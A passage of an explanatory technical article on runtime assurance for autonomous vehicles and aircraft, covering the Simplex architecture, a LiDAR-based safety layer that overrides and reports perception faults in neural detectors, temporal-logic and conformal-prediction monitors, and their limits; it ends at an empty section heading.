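# Fault monitoring and reporting between safety monitors and learned components in autonomous systems

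## Learned components, safety monitors and the link between them

Runtime assurance is a method of keeping a machine safe while it runs software that nobody has managed to verify. A second, much simpler program checks the first during operation and overrides it when necessary. Engineers developed the method for control systems. It now matters for autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots because they increasingly depend on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone could read and check. In most designs, the checking program can only replace a bad action with a safe one. In some newer designs, it also reports the fault to the part of the system that contains the network, to try to improve the network's next action or next version.

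A self-driving car may encounter a stopped vehicle on the road. A neural network, the detector, turns data from the car's cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser beams) into a list of objects. A planner picks a path around the listed objects, and a controller steers and brakes to follow that path. If the detector leaves the stopped vehicle off the list, the planner and controller receive no information about it, so the car does not brake for it.

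The detector is a *learned component*, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data. A *safety monitor* checks such a component, or the state of the whole car, at runtime and decides whether a fault has occurred. This car's monitor could use a plain geometric algorithm to search the LiDAR data for anything standing up from the road, then compare the findings with the detector's list.

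In September 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into the driver-assistance software openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured eleven (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The opening of an investigation does not establish what the software detected. In *Synergistic Redundancy*, Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022) cite their own survey of earlier fatal collisions involving autonomous driving, which found that a failure to detect the existence of an obstacle was established or suspected in every case.

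*Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, a page by the University of Illinois laboratory behind much of this work, gives one reason a detector can miss something the size of a car. These networks decide whether an object is present and what it is in a single step. A vehicle that fits none of the known classes well can therefore be left out of the list of detected objects, although its class hardly matters for braking.

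### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use *failure*, *error* and *fault* as Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues defined them in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise, and many errors never lead to a failure.

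In the example, the fault lies somewhere in the detector's trained parameters, which respond too weakly to the rear of this vehicle in this light. The fault may have been dormant for months when the stopped vehicle activates it. The error is that the object list omits the vehicle, and the failure is that the car does not brake. If the car had already been slowing for a red light, the error would have had no consequence.

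The words "adjudged or hypothesized" matter here because nobody can point to the faulty parameter in a network the way a programmer points to a wrong line of code. What counts as a fault also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Laprie's slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* trace the chain from fault to error to failure and then to a new fault, because the failure of one part is a fault for the part that relies on it. When the detector delivers the short list, it has already failed as a component, and that failure is a fault in the car as a whole. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses "fault" in this system-level sense and counts a missed detection as one. The term *obstacle existence fault* follows the same usage and means that the learned detector fails to register that an obstacle is there at all.

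The usage is practical because a monitor can compare outputs but cannot inspect their causes. It also means that a report of such a fault identifies a wrong output but not why the network produced it.

### Why testing cannot rule out rare faults

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is then

R(t) = e^(−λt),

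the exponential reliability function of the University of Illinois' lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The University of Pisa's *Dependability foundations*, another set of lecture slides, gives 10⁻⁹ as a design target for the rate of failures in avionics. Read that as failures per hour of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets the target, testers must run it without a single failure until e^(−λt) has fallen to 0.05, which takes about three billion hours. Ten thousand cars driving day and night would need some 34 years. A laxer target shortens the test in proportion. But every change to the network starts the clock again, strictly speaking, since the hours already driven are evidence about the old parameters.

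The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that test roads resemble the roads of the future. Learned components have what Bansal and colleagues call long-tail faults, which are spread over a very large number of situations that each almost never occur. Some of these faults look arbitrary to a person. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment by Su and colleagues in which altering a single pixel drastically changed a network's output. Simulation makes rare situations easier to test, but only those that a person or program has generated.

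Formal verification, the alternative to testing, tries to prove that a property of a network holds for all inputs in some range, but it still takes too much computation for networks as large as those in modern driving software. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to specification as a further obstacle. A proof needs an exact statement of correct behaviour, and there is no formula for what a stopped vehicle looks like in pixels. They also consider tests of a model's accuracy to be limited evidence about the safety of the system around it.

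### The Simplex architecture

When a complex component is hard to verify, a simple, verified component can be used to control it. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) sets out this idea, which the Simplex architecture implements. The architecture has three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple, verified *fallback controller*, and a decision module that switches between them.

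Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Bubble sort is slow but easy to verify, while a hypothetical faster program is too intricate to verify. The two run in separate virtual machines, and the fast program can rearrange the items in the list but cannot add, change or delete them. When it finishes, a verified routine checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The output is therefore always correct, however bad the fast program is. Sha notes that this would hold even if a human did the fast sorting.

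Driving and flying do not allow quite the same trick, because one often cannot determine whether a given command is the correct one. Sha's answer is to ask for less. A command of unknown quality is safe to carry out as long as the state it leads to is one the fallback controller can still handle. Write *S* for the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe, *x* for the present state, *u* for the proposed command and *f*(*x*, *u*) for the state that follows. The rule is then:

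- if *f*(*x*, *u*) lies in *S*, carry out *u*;
- otherwise, hand control to the fallback controller.

A system that starts in *S* never leaves it, provided the fallback controller's commands also keep it there. A command that passes the check is a *recoverable action*. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 7.5 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop. Holding that speed for another tenth of a second is recoverable if a stopped vehicle is 60 metres ahead, but not if it is 20 metres ahead. The decision module therefore has to act before anything looks wrong.

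Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years by then. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. In any such arrangement, the designers must separately verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it does its job correctly under all the faults they have assumed.

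### Mission layer and safety layer

A Boeing 777 has a secondary controller that can fly the aircraft, but cars have no comparable fallback. To drive through a city, a fallback controller would need to find lanes, read signals and predict what pedestrians will do. Bansal and colleagues observe that nobody has built one without essentially replicating the existing driving software. A replica would not help much, since a second copy of the same network would miss any stopped vehicle that the first copy missed.

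The decision module of a Simplex system needs the state *x*, which in the car example includes the distance to the vehicle ahead. If the module takes this distance from the detector that missed the vehicle, it treats the road as empty and approves the command to drive on. Earlier adaptations of Simplex to cars handled faults in control software and in the physical vehicle, but not in perception.

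Bansal and colleagues divide the system differently, into a mission layer and a safety layer. The *mission layer* drives the car from one place to another and contains all the neural networks. The *safety layer* contains only software that engineers can analyse and verify. It must be able to bring the car to a safe state, but need not be able to complete the journey. In their reference design, the mission layer is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software. The safety layer runs a geometric LiDAR algorithm with a proved detection range and compares the obstacles it detects with Apollo's list. If Apollo has missed an obstacle that the car could hit within its stopping time, the safety layer applies the emergency brake. This is an *override*, and the fault that causes it is a *critical fault*.

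The safety layer therefore guards a single function, detecting that obstacles exist. This is far easier than duplicating a driver, because the layer does not need to tell a van from a skip. Designers can add guards for other functions later, one at a time. The guarantee is narrow, however. In a 2024 account of much the same safety layer, under the name Perception Simplex, Bansal and colleagues describe a deer that jumps into the road. The safety layer brakes while the mission layer fails to detect the deer. As soon as the mission layer detects it, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits the deer, because hitting it may be better than swerving into traffic and the safety layer cannot judge that.

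The layers must also be isolated well enough to meet Sha's requirement that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. The 2022 paper lists three ways to do this: separate computers, separate groups of processor cores, or a hypervisor (software that keeps several systems apart on one machine). Its simulations ran both layers on the same machine, and it left isolation to later work.

### Reporting every fault

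The safety layer described so far can brake the vehicle but does not tell the mission layer what went wrong. The central proposal of *Synergistic Redundancy* is that it should also send a *fault report*. For each fault it detects, critical or not, the safety layer informs the mission module responsible, so that the module can correct the fault in the short term and improve its learned behaviour in the long term. For example, the detector that missed the stopped vehicle could process that region of the image again at higher resolution.

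Reporting non-critical faults as well as critical ones provides much more information. If the detector misses a parked van two lanes away, the car has no need to brake, and a system that only overrides would do nothing. Yet the same weakness may matter a great deal when the next van is in the car's own lane. The Perception Simplex paper reports that only 7,565 of 93,030 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision in a sample of recorded driving from the robotaxi company Waymo. If a detector missed these obstacles as often as the others, about eleven out of every twelve faults would be non-critical. The real ratio will differ, because distant objects are harder for both layers to detect and a fault that the safety layer misses is never reported.

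The original form of Simplex treats the complex component as a black box, and the decision module needs only its command. As the sorting example showed, this is a strength because the guarantee holds for any component, including a later replacement. But a decision module that detects only that the car is about to leave the safe set cannot identify whether the detector, the planner or the controller was at fault, so it cannot direct a report to the faulty component. *Synergistic Redundancy* therefore requires the mission layer to expose its intermediate outputs, which Apollo already publishes internally. Zheng and colleagues argue for the same kind of openness on more general grounds, since treating large models as black boxes obscures how perception, reasoning and physical behaviour are connected.

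Bansal and colleagues also compare their design with Certified Control, in which a monitor checks each proposed action against sensor data before the car carries it out. This check comes after planning, whereas a safety layer that runs alongside the detector can report a missed vehicle before the planner has finished its path. However, Certified Control intervenes only when the fault has made the proposed action unsafe, while the safety layer of *Synergistic Redundancy* may brake for a missed obstacle that the planned path would have avoided anyway. An older design, Neural Simplex, did pass information from the safe side to the learned side, but only to improve a low-level controller that learns by trial and error.

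The mission layer does not have to act on the reports. This protects the guarantee, because the safety layer brakes for the stopped vehicle whether or not the detector uses the reports.

### Three separate claims

It is easy to run together what an override does and what a report does, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

**Overriding keeps the system safe.** The car brakes before it reaches the stopped vehicle. This claim concerns only the safety layer, and designers can prove it under stated conditions on speed, weather and obstacle size. The 2022 simulations tested it with a stationary vehicle in the car's path and injected detection faults.

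**Reporting improves the next action.** The detector or planner receives the report and produces a better action than an emergency stop, such as a lane change. This works only if the module can use the report and has enough time before braking becomes unavoidable. The 2022 paper did not test this, but *Synergistic Simplex* did four years later by letting the safety layer request a new action before taking over.

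**Reporting improves the next model.** After training on recorded faults, the detector registers stopped vehicles that it used to miss, without help from the safety layer. Avižienis and colleagues call this fault removal. An override or a corrected action is fault tolerance, because the system avoids a failure but the fault remains, so a corrected action is not evidence that the network has learned anything. Retraining may also introduce new faults, and the reports are less reliable as training data than as grounds for braking. The LiDAR algorithm is proven to detect every sufficiently large obstacle within range, but the proof does not rule out false alarms. A false alarm that triggers the override causes a needless stop, whereas a detector trained on it learns to report a vehicle that isn't there. *Synergistic Redundancy* proposes using fault reports for training but does not test this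 experimentally.

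## How a monitor detects a fault in a learned component

A system can override, correct or learn from a fault only if a monitor detects that the learned component is wrong. The monitor has to do this without having the right answer, because a program that always had the right answer could replace the learned component. Designers therefore give the monitor something easier to test. Some monitors compare the component's output with that of a simpler program. Others check whether the machine could still stop after the resulting action, apply rules to the output over several seconds, or measure how unusual the input is.

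### Comparing the detector with a simpler algorithm

A second program is a useful check on the first only if it does not share the first program's faults. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work with learned agents, cites operating experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main concern is software faults common to every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs.

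In the safety layer of Bansal and colleagues, the different design is Depth Clustering, an algorithm by Bogoslavskyi and Stachniss that involves no training. A LiDAR sends out beams in vertical columns, and each beam that returns gives the position of one point. Depth Clustering takes neighbouring points in a column and computes the slope of the line between them:

α = atan2(difference in height, difference in horizontal distance).

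The angle α is close to 0° on a flat road, where the points lie at the same height, and close to 90° on the back of a van, where they lie one above the other. The algorithm discards points as ground if α is below a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10° in their tests on recorded driving. It then clusters the remaining points and draws a box around each cluster.

Whether the algorithm detects a low obstacle depends on the slope between the point where one beam strikes the road in front of it and the point where the next beam strikes the obstacle. If the points are 1 m apart horizontally and the second is 30 cm higher, the slope is about 17° and the algorithm keeps the second point. If they are 2 m apart, the slope is only 8.5°, and the algorithm treats the obstacle as road unless a higher beam also strikes it. Because the beams spread out with distance, an obstacle further away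 has to be taller to be detected.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), turned this geometry into a *detectability model*, a proved condition on an obstacle's size and distance under which the algorithm always detects it. For the LiDAR in their simulations, Bansal and colleagues derive

y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034,

where *y* is the obstacle's height and *x* its distance from the sensor, both in metres. The constants depend on the sensor, and a LiDAR with 64 beams gives a longer guaranteed range than one with 32. The algorithm may still detect an obstacle that fails the condition, but the designers cannot count on it.

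The model also comes with three validity constraints:

- The obstacle must be wider than the horizontal gap between beams.
- It must stand beyond the point where the lowest beam strikes the road, about 6.7 m away for the main LiDAR in Waymo's recordings. Other sensors have to cover the space nearer the car.
- Each beam must return from the first obstacle in its path, without fading on the way or bouncing off something in the air.

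#### Why the check needs no object classes

Depth Clustering does not identify what an object is. Bansal and colleagues' requirements cover only an obstacle's position and extent, which a car needs to know to avoid hitting it. In their tests, a detection counts if it covers at least 75% of the obstacle and overestimates its distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%. They do not limit underestimates because these only make the car brake early.

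In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2025), a review of monitors for learned perception, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues describe a problem with ignoring object classes. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would hardly be usable. Comparing the layers avoids much of this problem because the safety layer brakes only for objects that the network missed. The planner still has the network's classes for all other objects.

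The comparison runs whenever either layer updates its list of objects. For each obstacle on the safety layer's list, the program checks whether the network's detections adequately cover it. The program never checks the network's list for objects that the LiDAR algorithm lacks. It can therefore detect that the network missed a van, but not that the network reported a van that isn't there or gave a real van the wrong class or speed.

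#### From detection range to safe speed

The detectability model gives a speed limit below which the car can always stop in time. Take an obstacle 0.75 m high, the figure that Bansal and colleagues use for the back of a sedan. The model guarantees detection up to

(0.75 + 0.034) / 0.037 ≈ 21.2 m.

The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 m in clear air, so the obstacle's height is what limits the guarantee. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 m leaves a stopping distance *D* of about 21.1 m. In that distance the car must cover the ground it travels during the computer's delay *L*, then brake to a halt at deceleration *a*:

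vL + v²/(2a) = D.

Solving for the speed gives

v = −aL + √((aL)² + 2aD).

With *a* = 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 s, the maximum safe speed is 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h.

The result depends heavily on obstacle height. For an object 30 cm high, the guaranteed range falls to 9 m and the safe speed to 11.5 m/s. With the better LiDAR in Waymo's recordings, the exact bound on height stays below half a metre throughout the sensor's 75 m range, which would allow about 33 m/s for a half-metre obstacle under the same braking assumptions. Delay matters less. Bansal and colleagues' calculation assumes a total of 10 milliseconds, but they later measured worst cases of 38 milliseconds for obstacle detection and 10 for fault handling. Using the measured figures, which exclude time spent waiting for sensor data, lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s.

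Bansal and colleagues tested the limit in 2,400 simulated runs, with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. In one set of runs, they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. These runs had the same outcomes as immediate braking when the starting speed was below the limit, but more collisions when it was above.

They also ran Depth Clustering on their sample of 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings and checked the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison with the dataset's labels accepted 7,402 detections. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or offset from it, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. This is good evidence for the model in clear weather, although the researchers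 who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system.

#### Fog

Fog absorbs the beams and shortens the LiDAR's range. According to the Beer–Lambert law, the share of power left after a distance *R* is e^(−σR), where σ measures how strongly the air absorbs light. A given sensor needs the same minimum power in any weather, so the product σR at the limit of its range stays constant and

range in fog = (σ in clear air / σ in fog) × range in clear air.

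Bansal and colleagues give typical σ values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for fog. Haze therefore cuts the simulated LiDAR's range from 100 m to 10 m. This is less than the 21.2 m the obstacle's height would allow, so the weather now limits the range, and the speed formula gives a safe speed of 12.1 m/s. In fog the range is 1 m and the safe speed is 3.6 m/s. They also suggest a simpler rule of driving at a third of the clear-weather limit in haze and a tenth in fog. For this obstacle, that means about 5.9 and 1.8 m/s, which is more cautious than necessary.

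They present all this as a rule of thumb. It counts only the power that the air absorbs, but an echo also weakens by spreading out. It spreads less over a short distance, so the true range in fog should be somewhat longer. However, the formula assumes good brakes, and an icy road would lower the limit further. If the air becomes too thick for slowing down to help and the monitor has found no fault, the safety layer can send the mission layer a request to pull over.

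#### Limits of the comparison

The comparison cannot detect an obstacle that both layers miss, which is most likely when the object is lower than the design height or when beams fail to return. Its false alarms come mainly from returns off dust, smoke or spray. The same geometry could also make a short ramp steeper than 10° look like an obstacle.

Ferreira and colleagues describe two similar comparisons built by other researchers. One checks a network's division of an image into regions against the shapes in LiDAR data, and the other treats disagreements between two similar cameras as possible missed detections. They consider such checks very powerful, but only for tasks that involve geometry. For example, no simple sensor can confirm that a traffic sign shows 50 and not 80.

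### Checking the proposed action

A monitor can also test only the network's final command and ignore the network's perception of its surroundings. To do this, it needs the *recoverable region*, the set *S* in Sha's rule, which contains all the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the system safe.

Take a small rover whose fallback controller simply brakes at *a* = 0.5 m/s². Let *d* be the distance to a wall ahead, *v* the speed and *T* the time until the next command, here 0.2 s. A command to accelerate at *u* leads to

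v′ = v + uT and d′ = d − vT − ½uT².

The monitor allows the command if the rover could still stop afterwards with a margin *m* of 0.15 m to spare:

v′²/(2a) + m ≤ d′.

Suppose the rover is 1.5 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s. If the learned controller proposes to hold that speed, the rover will be 1.3 m from the wall at the next step. It will need 1.0 m to stop plus a 0.15 m margin, a total of 1.15 m, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller instead proposes to accelerate at 0.5 m/s², the rover will be 1.29 m from the wall and moving at 1.1 m/s. It will need 1.21 m plus the margin, a total of 1.36 m, so the monitor rejects the command even though the rover's current state is the same.

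After holding its speed for one step, the rover is 1.3 m from the wall. Holding that speed for another step would leave 1.1 m, which is less than 1.15 m, so the fallback controller brakes now. The rover stops 0.3 m from the wall.

This check depends on the braking rate it assumes. On a dusty floor where the rover slows at only 0.35 m/s², it needs 1.43 m to stop, so it hits the wall if it starts braking 1.3 m away. If designers used this lower rate in the check, the monitor would reject even the first command to hold speed, which would be a false alarm on a clean floor. Most false alarms in this kind of check come from assumptions that have to cover the worst case.

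The check also needs a distance that does not come from the component under test. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. Its designers can express this requirement as a check that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. The monitor tests only commands, so it misses detection faults that do not change the command and produces fewer fault reports than a comparison of object lists.

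The recoverable region is harder to work out for a larger machine, because several controllers act at once and update at different rates. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) divides the work by component. It specifies each component's assumptions about the others and its guarantees in return, then derives the component's switching condition from those assumptions. *GURU* also applies the Simplex pattern at several levels, using a rules engine to choose between learned agents and validated algorithms.

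### Rules over time

A single odd reading often means little. If a network that estimates an aircraft's heading is wrong for one camera frame, the controller will correct the course before anyone notices, but the same error lasting several seconds can take the aircraft off the runway. Temporal logic is a notation for rules that depend on time in this way, with operators for "always", "eventually" or "throughout the last two seconds".

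He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), used such rules to monitor a network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. From the image of a camera on the wing, the network estimates the *cross-track error*, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle between its nose and the line. A simple controller steers by these two numbers. A monitoring program called R2U2 reads them along with other signals, typically once or ten times a second, and evaluates a set of rules. One of the rules is

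(−10° ≤ he ≤ 10°) ∨ ¬H[2 s](he < −10° ∨ he > 10°).

Here *he* is the heading error, ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and H[2 s] means "throughout the last two seconds". The rule holds if the heading error is within 10° of zero or has been outside that range for less than two seconds. The monitor would process made-up readings, taken once a second, as follows.

| Time (s) | Heading error | Outside ±10° now? | Outside throughout the last 2 s? | Rule |
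|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3° | no | no | holds |
| 1 | 12° | yes | no | holds |
| 2 | 4° | no | no | holds |
| 3 | 11° | yes | no | holds |
| 4 | 13° | yes | no | holds |
| 5 | 12° | yes | yes | violated |
| 6 | 6° | no | no | holds |

The single out-of-range reading at second 1 does not trigger an alarm. The monitor raises an alarm at second 5 because the readings at seconds 3, 4 and 5 are all out of range.

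The two-second tolerance prevents false alarms but also delays real ones. Another rule limits taxi speed to 5 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft pointing 10° away from the line drifts about 1.7 m sideways in two seconds. For comparison, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) reports that Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, a network that does the same job, is to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

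The TaxiNet researchers also let the aircraft start up to 8 m off the line. For those tests, they relaxed the requirement to a temporal rule that the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. A monitor can report a violation as soon as the aircraft is more than 1.5 m from the line after the tenth second, but it can confirm compliance only when the run ends. The simulator supplied the aircraft's true position, which a monitor on a real runway would not have.

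#### Where the thresholds come from

To choose the 10° and two-second values, He and colleagues get much of their information from SYSAI, a statistical tool that runs the aircraft in a flight simulator under many conditions and models where it succeeds and where it fails. A single taxi run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI saves time by concentrating its runs near the boundary between success and failure. Zheng and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, with testing supplying the observed failures and calibrated thresholds that a runtime monitor uses.

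The analysis found limits that a designer would probably not have guessed. When the largest permitted deviation was 40 feet, the tracker's success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Earlier images were darker than those in the training data, and in the afternoon the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway. In a follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024), He and Schumann turned this finding into a rule that allows the tracker to operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. That window seems generous, because they report that performance drops after 2 p.m.

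Dirt on the camera lens shows how this kind of analysis can reduce false alarms. A cautious monitor would shut the network down for any spot above a certain size. He and colleagues found that a spot does no harm over much of the image, but causes failures near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel. Their monitor works in steps:

1. A conventional algorithm locates the obstruction in the image.
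2. The monitor compares its position with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas and computes a risk value.
3. Temporal rules discard brief obstructions and rule out other explanations, such as darkness.
4. If the risk persists, the monitor signals a switch that can replace the network with a fallback.

In the 2024 version, the replacement can be a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. Another rule limits how often control can switch, so that it does not alternate rapidly.

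Other rules in the 2024 set check that the aircraft does not point further right for ten seconds when it is already right of the line, and that the network's outputs do not freeze or jump about. All of these rules can miss an error that looks normal. For example, if the aircraft is pointing 15° off the line but the network steadily reports 3°, the heading rule never fires. He and Schumann include a navigation signal such as GPS to help catch such errors, but do not treat it as verified.

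Both papers give success rates for the tracker but no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitor. They show that engineers can derive sensible rules from simulation, but not how many real faults such rules would catch.

### Novelty and confidence tests

The remaining approach is to measure how much an input differs from the network's training data and reject the network's output when the difference is too large. A network is more likely to be wrong about an input unlike anything it was trained on.

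A network's own scores are a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A classifier usually ends with a step called softmax, which scales its scores to add up to one. This doesn't make them reliable probabilities, and networks often give a wrong answer a score close to one. Ferreira and colleagues review many alternatives. One is to train a separate network to compress and reconstruct images, and to treat a badly reconstructed image as unusual. Another is to run the same network several times with some of its units randomly switched off, and to treat disagreement among the runs as a sign of uncertainty. Others look for unusual patterns of activity inside the network.

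#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction scores how much an input differs from examples whose correct labels are known. Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components*, used it on a simulated underwater vehicle with six thrusters. A neural network uses the thruster commands, the thruster speeds and the requested change of heading to detect whether a thruster has weakened. The learned component is therefore itself a fault detector, which the conformal test monitors.

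A simplified version has only two possible answers, "healthy" and "weak". The designers set aside some labelled examples as a calibration set. For each one they compute a *nonconformity score*, which measures how badly the example fits its own label. Stojcsics and colleagues divide its distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the centre of the nearest other class. A second network supplies the distances, after training that places examples of the same class close together. Suppose ten calibration examples have the scores

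0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3.

A new input is 2 units from the centre of "weak" and 4 from the centre of "healthy". With the label "weak", its score is 2/4 = 0.5. Six of the ten calibration scores are at least that large, so this label has a *p-value* of 0.6. With the label "healthy", the score is 4/2 = 2. No calibration score is that large, so the p-value is 0. The network's answer is "weak". The *credibility* of this answer is its p-value, 0.6. Its *confidence* is one minus the highest p-value of any other answer, here 1 − 0 = 1.

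A second input lies far from both classes, 20 units from "weak" and 22 from "healthy". Its scores are 0.91 and 1.1, and only one calibration example scores as high as either. Both p-values are 0.1, so the answer "weak" has a credibility of 0.1 and a confidence of 0.9. The low credibility shows that neither label fits well, even though the confidence is high.

If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, the correct label will receive a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in twenty, so designers can set the monitor's false-alarm rate in advance. This no longer holds when conditions change, which is when a novelty test is most needed. A low p-value is still a warning then, but designers can no longer calculate how often it will be a false alarm.

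#### Results on the underwater vehicle

Stojcsics and colleagues carried out over 400 simulated runs. They used 349 to gather data and then tested the system on 60 missions with sharper turns, three for each of 20 thruster faults. To decide whether to accept an answer, their monitor computes

0.9 × credibility − 0.3 × confidence

and accepts the answer if the result exceeds −0.1. In the example above, the first input gives 0.24 and passes, while the second gives −0.18 and fails. A search for the best trade-off on separate test data produced the two weights. The negative one is odd, since it means that higher confidence counts slightly against an answer, and the paper does not explain it.

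On its own, the network classified 84.05% of the test inputs correctly. With the monitor, the paper reports a recall of 98.37%, an accuracy of 93.85% and a rejection rate of 12.54%. These figures fit together if recall means the share of correct answers that the monitor accepted, and accuracy the share of its decisions to accept or reject that were right. On that reading, 1,000 answers divide up roughly like this:

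| | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor accepts | 827 | 48 |
| Monitor rejects | 14 | 112 |

The error rate among accepted answers is therefore about 5.5%, down from 16% without the monitor. The monitor rejected few correct answers, but it let through 30% of the wrong ones. Some of those errors may have been harmless, such as confusing two neighbouring levels of thruster weakness. The paper compares a recall of 98.37% with the monitor to 84.05% for the network alone. On this reading, that comparison is misleading, because a network whose answers nobody rejects has a recall of 100%. The comparison with softmax is more informative. When Stojcsics and colleagues accepted only answers with a softmax score above 0.99, they rejected 81% of all answers.

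Rejecting an answer can be unsafe because the vehicle then carries on as if its thrusters were healthy. If the monitor rejects a correct warning, the system misses the fault at least until the next reading a second later.

The complete system still helped the vehicle finish more missions. Without fault detection, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of the 60 missions. When it could detect the weak thruster and adjust the others, it failed to finish only six, all with severe faults in a rear thruster. (The paper's text attributes the six failures to runs without detection, but its tables show that they occurred in runs with it.) The adjustment came an average of 2.4 seconds after the fault. All the missions were simulated. They resembled the training runs apart from the sharper turns, so the study does not test the monitor on anything very unfamiliar.

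#### How well such monitors work

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that existing research does not support a firm verdict on these techniques, because the papers evaluate them in different ways and report conflicting results. In an earlier study, Ferreira's group tested several methods and found that some performed poorly despite good results in the original publications.

Researchers often test whether a monitor can detect novelty, such as images from a different dataset, when they should test whether it can detect the network's errors. A network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and misclassify one much like its training data. The best image classifier that the review cites is right about 91% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so it misclassifies about one image in eleven even without novelty. According to the review, monitors based on softmax scores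 show promise at detecting novelty, but they appear to perform worse at detecting the network's actual mistakes.

False alarms also make these monitors hard to use in a vehicle. A common way to evaluate a monitor is to set its threshold so that it accepts 95% of valid inputs, then count how many invalid ones it catches. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, a monitor at that setting would reject a valid image every two seconds on average. If the network made a mistake on one image in a thousand and the monitor caught 95% of the mistakes, about 98% of its alarms would still be false. Temporal rules can filter out isolated alarms, but they add delay, and errors tend to occur in runs of successive images.

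Results from stored images may also make a system look better than it is. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that tests on stored data had missed, and they recommend that researchers judge a monitor by its effect on the whole machine. On present evidence, a novelty test is a reasonable way to raise warnings and find examples for engineers to examine, but it does not provide a guarantee comparable to the one the detectability model gives for a stationary obstacle within range.

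### When the monitor is the one that is wrong

The monitor can be wrong when the two layers disagree, even if it is proven to detect every sufficiently large obstacle. For example, a car may be following a lorry at 17 m/s when the lorry turns off onto a dirt track and leaves a cloud of dust over the lane, 20 m ahead of the car. The camera network correctly reports an empty lane. The LiDAR's beams reflect off the dust, Depth Clustering draws a box around it, and the comparison treats the box as an obstacle that the network missed. The safety layer then brakes hard and sends a false fault report.

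The dust breaks the constraint that beams must return from the first real obstacle in their path. If the safety layer detected this, it could slow down or send the mission layer a request to pull over instead. Bansal and colleagues leave it to methods from other research to detect such conditions. If those methods fail, the two lists of objects look the same as if the network had missed a real vehicle.

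Researchers disagree about how much harm a needless stop does. Bansal and colleagues regard false alarms as a loss of performance, not a danger, and point out that even in very dense fog the false returns lie within a foot of the sensor. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking might itself be unsafe on a motorway. Their warning is fair, because the guarantee covers stationary obstacles ahead of the car but not the traffic behind it. Bansal and colleagues report one simulation on this point. Brief false detections hardly affected the car's speed, but the car started at 1 m/s and the obstacle was in the next lane.

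Designers could require an obstacle to persist before the car brakes. This would filter out brief returns, but not a cloud of dust, which lasts longer. Waiting an extra 0.2 s would also lower the maximum safe speed in the earlier calculation from 17.7 to 16.3 m/s. Designers could also let the camera network prevent braking when it reports a clear road. This would avoid the needless stop, but the network also reports a clear road when it misses a stopped vehicle.

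## What a fault report says and how it reaches the learned component

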